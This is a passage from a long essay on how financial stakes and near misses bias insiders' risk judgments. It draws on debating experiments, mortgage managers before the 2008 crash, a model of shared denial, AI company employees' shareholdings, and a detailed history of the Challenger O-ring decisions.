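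*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which reviews such experiments, reports that telling participants their side before they read the file widened the gap between the two sides' predictions by about $25,500, or 0.93 standard deviations. About 72% of the pairs who knew their sides first reached a settlement, compared with 94% of the others. A later replication found effects on beliefs about half as large, which is still a sizeable bias.

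Much of the distortion may happen while people take in the evidence. In experiments Kunda describes, people who expected to have to justify their judgments to others were less prone to some common biases, but only if they expected this before they saw the evidence. An engineer who already works for a reactor company when she first reads about its risks is like the litigant who knows his side before reading the case file.

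Auditors and financial advisers are closer than litigants to an engineer whose job is to judge safety, because litigants are supposed to be partisan. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman found that people in the role of auditor favoured the side they were affiliated with, even in private judgments for which they were paid to be objective. In another experiment, included in a review by Schwardmann and colleagues, Chen and Gesche offered some participants a commission for recommending a particular investment. They were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to choose the investment for themselves, which they would have had no reason to do if they had recommended it only for the commission.

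Schwardmann and colleagues then looked for the same effect among people who argue for pleasure and prestige. At four international debating competitions, the organizers randomly assigned debaters to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters just before they spoke. One debate, for instance, was about whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. Debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks.

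At the start of the tournament, the two sides gave the same average answers to factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by about 7 percentage points on how likely the convenient facts were to be true, and by about 6 points on the chance that the side in favour would win most of the debates in other rooms. Because the second question left out the debater's own room, confidence in one's own talent could not explain that gap.

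To separate private belief from advocacy, the researchers paid for accuracy. A debater who gave a statement the probability r won a prize with probability

1 − (R − r)²

where R is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If she really believes that the probability is p, her overall chance of winning works out as 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², which is highest when she reports r = p. But small exaggerations cost her very little. If she believes 50% and reports 57%, her chance of winning falls by about half a percentage point, which is worth 25 cents when the prize is €50.

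Payment alone therefore doesn't prove that the debaters were sincere, and a tenfold increase in the prize made no clear difference to their answers. Other results are stronger evidence of sincerity. Most of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day, after debaters had taken part in at least one unrelated debate. They also admitted that the other side had good arguments. They could list more opposing arguments after the hour-long debate than before it, yet the gap between the two sides remained about as large.

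Some of this bias may come from what people attend to rather than what they want to believe. Debaters had prepared arguments mainly for their own side, and Schwardmann and colleagues think the debaters failed to allow for that when judging the facts. Similarly, an engineer who spends her days making a reactor work will know many reasons why it should succeed, even if she has no wish to deceive herself. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts as the others, but their confidence that their side had the better case was just as biased.

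Self-deception might also help people persuade others. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people took an intelligence test and bet on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident in their bets, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. A founder may likewise find it easier to convince investors that a reactor is safe if she believes it herself.

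These effects look small beside those of selection. The debaters' 7-point gap means that each side moved about 3.5 points from the middle. In log-odds, a shift from 50% to 46.5% equals one from 10% to about 9%. Even an effect three times as large would lower an estimate of 10% only to about 7%. In the earlier example, where people above a cut-off of 10% stayed out, selection alone cut the average estimate from 5% to 2.4%. But the debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes. Nobody knows whether the bias grows over the fifteen years an engineer may spend on a project, or fades as she learns more.

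### Did mortgage managers believe in the market they sold?

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) used the homes of managers who turned American mortgages into securities to infer what they believed about house prices before the crash of 2007 to 2009. These managers could lose a large part of their savings by misjudging house prices, far more than the few cents a debater loses by misjudging a fact.

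A manager's private home purchases are better evidence of what she believed about the housing market than anything she told a client. If she expected a crash, she could still have profited from selling mortgage securities at work, because other people would bear most of the losses, but she would have had little reason to buy a second home with her own money. Such purchases can therefore help test the assumption, common after the crash, that the managers had known it was coming and carried on for their bonuses.

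Cheng and colleagues sampled 400 of these managers from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in 2006, and traced their homes through public records. They compared the managers with 400 lawyers who did not specialize in property and with 400 equity analysts, who assess companies' shares for investors. The analysts worked for similar firms but did not cover housebuilders. In 2005 the managers made 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts was statistically clear after adjusting for age and for already owning several homes, but the difference from the lawyers was not.

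The managers did not sell in time either. From 2004 to 2006 they were slightly less likely than the analysts to sell a home without buying another. Cheng and colleagues calculated that the managers' housing investments over the whole decade returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts'. Managers who issued mortgage securities also traded homes less successfully than managers who bought such securities as investments, although one would most suspect the issuers of knowing that the securities were bad.

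Their bonuses are another possible explanation. Among managers who bought homes, average income was 37% higher during the boom than in the years before it, and people with more money often buy bigger houses whatever they think about prices. Cheng and colleagues reply that a manager who foresaw the crash should also have foreseen the end of her bonuses, and so should have bought a cheaper home relative to her income. Yet the average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income. Once the crash came, they were also unusually likely to sell the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had expected their high incomes to last.

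Some managers may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as betting against the shares of housebuilders. They may also have been more willing than the analysts to take a risk that both groups judged equally large. Cheng and colleagues chose the analysts partly to guard against this, since people who work for similar firms probably have similar attitudes to risk. The managers were also not poor borrowers with risky loans, so we can learn little from their homes about what they thought of such loans. Still, most of them do not seem to have expected a general collapse in house prices.

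It is much less clear that the managers' jobs in mortgage finance made them optimistic. They chose those jobs, and people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to do so. Optimism was also common outside the industry. Bénabou and Tirole cite a 2003 survey in which about 90% of homeowners expected prices in their city to rise over the next several years. The managers may have made the same mistake as most homeowners, but with more money to invest.

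The most suggestive comparison is between securitization managers and property lawyers, who knew the property market but did not sell mortgage securities. In a preliminary 2012 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that the lawyers did better with their own homes. Knowing the market without having a stake in mortgage securities may have helped them. But the two groups differ in other ways too, and the published article leaves this comparison out of its main text.

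### How denial can spread among colleagues

A mortgage trader's job was in danger if her colleagues kept buying bad loans, however careful she was. The model of spreading denial mentioned earlier, from Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013), covers this kind of dependence. In it, people who receive bad news weigh the relief of denying it against the mistakes that denial causes, much like the worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model.

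A simplified case with two people shows how this works. Anna and Ben have both put their savings into a reactor company, and a reliable test shows that the design is flawed. Each will lose 10 units of money whatever they do. Someone who denies the problem puts in more money and loses another 6. This also costs the partner 4, because it delays a repair they both need. Someone who faces the news suffers dread equal to half the loss they foresee, while someone who denies it feels none. Anna's totals, counting money and dread together, are as follows.

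| | Ben faces the news | Ben denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna faces the news | 10 + 5 dread = 15 | 14 + 7 dread = 21 |
| Anna denies it | 10 + 6 mistakes = 16 | 14 + 6 mistakes = 20 |

Anna does better by matching Ben's choice. If he faces the news, she loses 15 units by facing it too and 16 by denying it. If he denies it, she loses 20 units by denying it too and 21 by facing it. The same is true for Ben, so the pair can settle into shared realism or shared denial. Shared denial leaves each of them 5 units worse off, but neither would gain by facing the truth alone.

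More generally, Anna denies the news if

c < s(B + D)

Here c is the loss from her own mistakes, s is the dread she feels per unit of foreseen loss, B is the loss she can't avoid, and D is the amount Ben's denial adds to B. If his denial hurts her, D is positive, which makes her more likely to deny the news too.

The effect reverses if Anna benefits from Ben's denial. Suppose he is so confident that he buys some of her shares for more than they are worth, which reduces her loss by 4, and his denial does her no other harm. If she faces the news, her loss is now 6, plus 3 for dread, for a total of 9. If she denies it, the total is 6 plus 6, or 12, so she is better off facing the news. Bénabou concludes that denial is contagious when it harms others and self-limiting when it helps them.

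Now suppose Anna could leave, and that selling her stake and finding another job would make her 17 worse off in all but free her from any further loss or dread. She would stay if Ben were realistic, since she would then be only 15 worse off, but leave if he were in denial, since both of her options for staying would then make her at least 20 worse off. Harmful denial should therefore spread most easily among people who can't easily get out, such as employees who can't yet sell their shares or anyone facing a global catastrophe.

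Bénabou finds that both realism and denial spread down hierarchies. A chief executive's mistakes can ruin a junior engineer, while the engineer's mistakes usually do the chief executive little harm, so the engineer has more reason to adopt the chief executive's denial than the reverse. Bénabou also finds that organizations face a tension over whether to tolerate dissent. In the example, a dissenter who convinces both Anna and Ben saves them 5 units each, but one who convinces only Anna leaves her worse off by 1, so she may not welcome the dissent.

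Bénabou's model shows that sensible people could lead each other into denial, but it doesn't show that this happened on Wall Street or anywhere else. Colleagues may also share a belief because each takes the others' confidence as evidence, which is often reasonable. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying how much people lose from their colleagues' mistakes. Larger losses should spread denial more if Bénabou's model is right, but should make little difference if people are only learning from each other.

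### Could insiders simply trust different evidence?

An insider accused of motivated reasoning can reply that she trusts different sources. She knows who ran the company's tests and how carefully, while her critics rely on newspapers and campaigners. The two engineers who ended up at 3% and 31% after seeing the same four tests could both be honest if each had good reason to distrust the results they discounted.

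This is a fair defence of a particular person. Experiments on debaters show that a stake can change people's beliefs when there is no difference in trust to begin with, but they don't show that it has changed hers.

Molnar and Loewenstein explain in *Thoughts and Players* that, in the standard economic view, someone with sparse and noisy information is as likely to underestimate a probability as to overestimate it. So if insiders' errors nearly always favor their own interests, something besides noise is causing them, though it could be selection rather than the stake itself.

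Bénabou and Tirole also suggest looking for emotion. Someone who is merely mistaken should welcome new information, whereas someone protecting a cherished belief may respond with anger. But an engineer may also be angry because she thinks an accusation is unfair, so anger is weak evidence in any single case. It is more informative to ask whether she would have trusted the same test if the result had been the opposite. If she called the test unrealistic before anyone knew the result, we have much less reason to suspect her of making excuses.

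A stake in a project can also affect whom people trust. An engineer who has spent years defending her company may sincerely regard its critics as unreliable, partly because she has paid close attention to their mistakes and little to her colleagues'. Her latest argument would then be sensible given whom she trusts, and nobody could tell from that argument alone that her trust came from a biased comparison.

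### Shares in AI companies

Many employees of AI companies own shares or options that could soon be worth a great deal. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. The company was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own share sale, probably for 2027, at a reported value of more than $1 trillion.

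Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in the company she works for, and a proposed safety rule would delay new products and reduce the company's value by a quarter. The rule would cost her $500,000, which gives her a motive to find it unnecessary. A serious accident could cost her even more, so she also has a motive to prevent one, but she may find it easier to believe that there won't be an accident.

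Employees who own shares also benefit from claims that AI is extremely powerful. Investors are unlikely to value a company at $2 trillion unless they expect its systems to do a lot of work that people now do. An engineer who considers AI a modest tool has to admit that her shares may be overpriced. But people who expect AI to be powerful also have more reason to fear it, so her stake could raise or lower her estimate of the danger.

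The most convenient belief for an employee who owns shares in an AI company is probably that AI will be immensely powerful and that her company can control it. So if owning shares distorts employees' beliefs, it should make them overconfident about control more than it makes them doubt that the technology could be dangerous. This is conjecture, because nobody seems to have measured it.

Some statements that Nolan reports fit this conjecture. According to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, people at Anthropic think that no rival will act as responsibly as they do, and that they therefore have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely. Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that more powerful models also seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. These beliefs make it easier to continue the work, though they could also be true.

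Owning shares in an AI company evidently doesn't stop people from voicing alarm, even about whether their own company can control what it builds. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that developers have no reliable way to align their systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development.

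Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees presumably own more shares, so if he is right, people with larger stakes in these companies are not less worried. In Bénabou's model, worried leaders would make their staff more realistic. But Marks was describing his own impression, and senior and junior employees differ in knowledge as well as shareholdings. We can't tell how worried any of them would be if they had no shares.

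A larger payment doesn't always change beliefs more. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got students to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. Schwardmann and colleagues report that, on a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than students who received no money did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. Dissonance theory predicts this, because $20 was a good enough reason to tell the lie. An AI researcher with a huge salary may likewise be able to admit that he is there for the money. But the debaters changed their beliefs without being paid to take a side, so a researcher who owns no shares could still talk himself into trusting his project.

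The method that Cheng and colleagues used on mortgage managers would work poorly here. An employee who sells her shares as soon as she can may doubt the company, or she may just want a house and safer investments. One who keeps them may still think extinction is likely, since the money from selling them would be no use to her after an extinction either. Researchers could learn more by paying employees to forecast smaller events, such as the number of serious security incidents at their company over the next year. They could then compare the forecasts of employees in similar jobs who own very different amounts of stock only because some joined shortly before the company's value jumped and others shortly after.

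## How did NASA come to accept damage to the Challenger's seals?

NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol designed the space shuttle's booster rockets so that hot gas would never touch the rubber seals in their joints. When gas did burn the seals, they kept flying the shuttle, and over the next four years they accepted more and more damage, each time with an engineering argument that it was tolerable. On 28 January 1986 the seals in one joint failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

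The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, blamed flawed decisions and poor communication. Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from this case, later studied much of the same evidence and concluded that people had made a mistake together.

### The joint and its two O-rings

Thiokol built each booster's steel case in segments because it had to send them by rail from Utah to Florida. At the launch site, workers stacked the segments, fitting a tongue on the rim of one into a groove on the rim of the next to form what engineers call a field joint. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap. Another pair sealed the joint between the case and the nozzle.

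Putty filled the space between the burning fuel and the rubber O-rings. At ignition, the gas was meant to push on the putty, which would compress the air behind it, and the air would press the primary O-ring into the gap. The second O-ring was a backup. Only air was supposed to touch the rings, so any burn on an O-ring meant the joint was not working as designed.

Thiokol based the joint on that of the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center that managed the boosters, describes important differences between the two joints. The Titan had insulation that kept hot gas away from its single O-ring, while the shuttle used putty. The shuttle's joint was also longer, to make room for a second O-ring, so it bent more easily.

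### Warnings from the first tests

In September 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure inside a burning motor. They expected the pressure to squeeze the joint tighter, but it bent the two sides apart by up to 0.052 inch (1.3 mm), an effect called joint rotation. The O-rings leaked only in the last of 20 pressure cycles, and Thiokol's engineers took this as evidence that the joint was sound.

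Some engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new one. In memos he drafted for his superior in 1978 and 1979, he warned of "catastrophic failure" and said the backup ring could come away from the metal altogether. The Commission found no reply to the memos.

Marshall's managers gave more weight to ground firings of whole motors, none of which leaked. But as *The Challenger Accident* explains, engineers had crawled inside the test motors beforehand and packed extra putty into any holes. The firings were therefore weaker evidence about flight than they seemed.

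In 1980 a review committee asked for more tests, including firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests already done or under way were enough. It then classified the joint as having a backup seal, though it acknowledged in the same document that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure.

### The first burns

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had burned 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring. Thiokol suspected that a hole in the putty had let through a narrow jet of gas, and began testing ways to apply the putty. Nobody raised the damage at the readiness review for the next flight.

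Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the backup ring. That December they reclassified the joint as one that could destroy the shuttle if a single seal failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters granted a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Yet managers went on reasoning as if the joint had two reliable seals. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the shuttle program, told the Commission he had assumed "there really would be redundancy most of the time".

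In February 1984, gas burned O-rings in two joints on the same flight. Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inch had still sealed. NASA approved the next flight, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement".

The margin between the worst predicted damage and the damage known to be survivable was thus about 5%. Later tests raised the survivable figure to 0.125 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the margin was a factor of about two and a half. He was comparing 0.125 inch with the 0.053 inch burned in 1981. Measured against the predicted maximum, the margin was only 39%.

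The 1984 decision followed a sequence that recurs in the history of the boosters, according to *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan 2015, first published in 1996). A signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. In this case the signal was the burned rings, which Thiokol acknowledged in a problem report. The engineers' review produced the figure of 0.090 inch, officials accepted the risk at the readiness review on 30 March, and the shuttle flew on 6 April. Afterwards, a burn of 0.05 inch fell within the predicted range, so it no longer gave anyone a reason to doubt the analysis.

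NASA and Thiokol were also causing some of the damage with a safety check. Before each flight, technicians blew air between the two rings to see whether the primary would seal. At low pressure, putty could hide a faulty ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the test pressure in stages. But the higher pressure made holes in the putty, through which gas could later reach the rings. According to the Commission, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in those joints' test pressure, and to 88% after the second. Both organizations knew about this side effect and accepted it to get a reliable check.

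### Gas gets past the first seal

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Most earlier burns had come from jets of gas striking a ring that had already sealed, but this time gas had rushed past rings before they sealed, which wears rubber away much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described it as a race between the ring sealing and being destroyed.

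Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the problem more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It still judged the condition "not desirable but... acceptable". It then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal moves away. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, the backup ring could be relied on to seal only during roughly the first sixth of a second.

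In June, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from a flight in April. The primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had also eroded the backup ring. Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

Mulloy said that the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that sealed. He said this ring had probably been faulty from the start and a leak check had missed the fault because its pressure was too low, so a check at higher pressure would prevent a repeat. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, people should also have doubted the similar analysis for the field joints. Mulloy could keep the old reasoning for the rest by treating the new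 damage as a special case.

Boisjoly drew the opposite lesson and warned in a memo of 31 July that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal in the field joints was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a repair. Thiokol set up a task force, but by October one manager had begun his report with the word "HELP!" and members were complaining that others in the company were delaying them.

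In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although the repair was unfinished. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was an error, and that he had meant to keep reviewing the problem flight by flight.

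The standard had by then moved a long way:

| Period | What people had expected | What they found | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–80 | Pressure closes the joint | Pressure opens it | An opening joint, with shims and larger O-rings |
| 1981–83 | Gas never reaches the rings, and the backup works | A burned ring, and a backup that may lose contact | One reliable seal |
| 1984 | Burns are rare | Burns in two joints on one flight | Burns of up to 0.090 inch |
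| Early 1985 | The first ring stops the gas | Soot beyond the first ring | Some gas past the first ring |
| Mid-1985 | No ring loses more than 0.090 inch | A loss of 0.171 inch | More flights, with a stronger leak check |

NASA would probably have rejected a proposal in 1977 to fly with gas leaking past the first O-ring. But by 1985, managers only had to accept a little more than they had the year before. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's phrase for this, "an incremental descent into poor judgment". In her view, engineering analysis and the safe return of each flight had convinced people that the joint was safe.

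### Production and structural secrecy

Vaughan argues that NASA kept accepting the damage partly because of a culture of production, in which people take for granted that they must balance safety against cost and schedule. SuperSummary quotes her view that such compromises were "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike". Flying with an imperfect part while working on a better one was ordinary practice, so nobody had to order an engineer to ignore a danger.

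NASA tried to save money on the booster from the beginning. It chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly for the company's low cost, although NASA's selection board ranked Thiokol last of four on design, development and verification. George Hardy, who managed the booster project in its early years, later said that the motor's tests were too few and too mild compared with those of the earlier Saturn rockets. Marshall had cut back on testing separate parts to save money in the short term.

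The other element is structural secrecy, which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* describes as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. Information can get lost this way even if nobody tries to hide it. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page briefing at Marshall discussed the effect of cold on the O-rings. The one-page version for headquarters did not mention temperature and called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". Yet for two years, NASA's own list of critical parts had shown the joint as lacking reliable redundancy.

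Accepting the damage also made it harder for others to notice. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program in 1986, told the Commission that the booster project did not count O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to his office. He therefore never received the reports that might have alerted him to the pattern. He also did not know about the launch constraint or its waivers.

Structural secrecy can't fully explain why NASA accepted the damage, though. The August 1985 briefing gave headquarters a list of all the earlier O-ring damage, and the Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The people who heard it learned much of the pattern, but they were also told it was safe to fly.

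### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight and about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked the company's engineers for a recommendation. At 8:45 that evening, Thiokol staff in Utah began a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida.

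Boisjoly argued that cold would harden the rubber O-rings. He compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". A hard ring would seal more slowly, and by the time the primary ring failed, the joint might have opened too far for the backup ring to work. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous flight.

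Hardy, by then a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data didn't change the case for flying with a single reliable seal. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*.

The data had gaps. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Another participant pointed out that gas had also got past a primary ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the 53°F flight was blacker and covered more of the joint, but this was a judgment from inspecting the parts. The 53°F flight was also only the coldest so far, and the engineers didn't know at what temperature the seal would fail.

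The engineers could have made a stronger case using data from earlier flights. The managers looked at the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings and saw damage on both cold and warm days. The Commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

The stronger leak check could have produced part of this difference, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised its pressure in the field joints. But a pattern remains among the fifteen flights from February 1984 onwards, which all had the stronger check there. Six of them had field-joint damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among those six is

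(6/15) × (5/14) × (4/13) × (3/12) ≈ 0.011

or about 1 in 90. (This somewhat overstates the evidence, since the comparison was chosen after the accident.) Neither Thiokol nor NASA made such an analysis before the launch.

At about 10:30 Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their objections until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said the managers had to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst earlier burn, and that the backup would seal if the primary failed.

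Lund later said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove that the joint would fail, so their uncertainty counted in favour of launching.

McDonald was in Florida and took no part in the private discussion. He told Mulloy he didn't believe anyone had qualified the whole booster even down to 40°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. McDonald said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch. When Thiokol came back with its new recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The joint was at about 31°F (−1°C) when Challenger took off the next morning.

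### A gamble or a mistake?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Many people took its report to mean that managers knew the launch was dangerous and gambled to stay on schedule.

Some of the testimony supports this. Mulloy acknowledged that he may have complained that waiting for 53°F could delay the launch until April. Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under great pressure. About fifteen minutes after the teleconference, Mulloy spoke to Aldrich about storms that could keep ships from recovering the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry is also evidence that Mulloy had been warned.

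Vaughan also suspected at first that managers had broken the rules. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls picking the three most controversial alleged violations and comparing them with NASA's written procedures. She found that the managers had followed the rules in all three cases. Her hypothesis "went into the trash can", and she eventually concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct". A waiver, for instance, was an official procedure for accepting a known risk, though it may look like evasion to an outsider.

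Mulloy's silence is harder to classify. He argued that he had no duty to tell Aldrich, because NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints and Thiokol had settled the matter. Aldrich said that the rules required managers to report critical problems to him. Someone who believed the joint was safe could obey that rule and still say nothing, so years of accepting damage may have affected what Mulloy thought he had to report. His failure to report the launch constraint of 1985 is a clearer lapse, because NASA required project managers to report such constraints to the program office. But it doesn't prove that he expected a disaster.

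NASA's managers also seem to have been ready that week to delay for a danger they recognized, rather than launch regardless of risk. They had called off the launch on 27 January because of strong crosswinds, and Hardy refused to proceed without Thiokol's agreement.

Engineers had also helped to make the damage acceptable. Thiokol's engineers dismissed Ray's warnings in the 1970s, and Boisjoly told the Commission that the backup seal's performance in the first fraction of a second had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" in normal conditions. This supports Vaughan's account of the years before the launch. Her account of the night before it has less support, because the engineers recommended waiting and Boisjoly heard none of them argue for launching.

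*The Challenger Accident* defends Marshall's managers more strongly. It argues that they had studied the joints carefully and believed them safe, and that the investigators judged their decisions in hindsight and gave too little weight to the successful tests. But it relies partly on what those managers said after the accident, when they had reputations to protect. The reasons they recorded beforehand are better evidence, though someone who privately feared a disaster could have signed the same documents.

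Pressure could also have distorted the managers' judgment without their knowing it. Mulloy took comfort from two tests at 30°F, neither of which used a real joint, but he found the engineers' evidence of danger inconclusive. Motivated reasoning would produce this double standard, but so would a habit of assuming the joint was safe until someone proved otherwise. The testimony does not show which explanation is right.

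William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that Thiokol's engineers opposed it almost unanimously. But he had heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F. He did not tell Aldrich, because Thiokol had since signed a recommendation to launch and Aldrich was not in his reporting line.

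## Does surviving near misses make people accept more risk?

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, although seals had burned on several of those flights. That record was weak evidence of safety, and the burned seals made it weaker still. Yet in experiments, people who learn of narrow escapes tend to take more risk afterwards, unless they see the escape as a disaster that almost happened.

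### What 24 successes prove

If each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 25, the chance of 24 flights without a failure is 0.96^24, or about 38%. So a shuttle that would crash once in 25 flights on average could easily have had a perfect record until January 1986.

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we can set (1 − p)^24 equal to 5% and solve for p:

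p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 12%

Any higher rate would have produced 24 successes less than 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives nearly the same answer.)

The record was even less useful for settling the disagreement inside NASA, where managers gave failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000 and engineers gave rates of around 1 in 100. The probability of 24 successes is almost 100% at the managers' rate and 79% at the engineers' rate, so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up 56% confident in the managers' figure.

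| Successes in a row | Chance of this run if 1 flight in 25 fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Factor favouring 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 45% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 38% | 12% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| 300 | 0.0005% | 1.0% | 20 |

Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 successes. A failure is far more informative than a success, because it is a thousand times as likely at a rate of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000. With Challenger included, the record of 25 flights favours the engineers' figure by almost 800 to 1.

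These calculations assume that every flight carries the same risk. But Challenger's seals were far colder than those on any of the 24 earlier flights, so the record had little bearing on the launch NASA was considering.

### Why surviving damage is different from having none

Suppose an engineer expects hot gas to burn a field-joint seal on 1 flight in 100. She has no idea how likely a burn is to destroy the shuttle, so she treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. These average one half, so she puts the chance of losing the shuttle this way at 0.5% per flight.

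She then sees burns on 7 of 24 flights, as in the shuttle's actual record for these joints, and the shuttle survives them all. For someone who began with no idea, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives the new estimate of the chance that a burn is fatal:

(fatal burns + 1)/(all burns + 2) = (0 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 1/9

So she is right to fear the next burn less, since her estimate of the danger from each burn has fallen from 50% to 11%. But burns now seem to happen on 29% of flights, so her estimate of the danger per flight should rise to about 3.2% (29% of 11%), more than six times what it was. If all 24 flights had been free of burns, she would have had no reason to raise it.

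A team that thinks only about whether the shuttle survived will notice only the reassuring half of this calculation. The small number of survivals is also easy to forget. Even if one burn in three were fatal, the shuttle would survive seven in a row about 6% of the time.

The burns also showed that the engineers had misunderstood the joint, so they had little basis for saying how much worse the damage could get.

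### How people judge a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version of the case. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed. Since chance separates a near miss from a failure, they were partly rewarding the manager for luck. An organization that promotes people on this basis will also promote some who take bad risks and get away with them.

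A second set of experiments tested how people act on such information. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on failures, but only one group read a further paragraph about near misses. That group chose a riskier option more often because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

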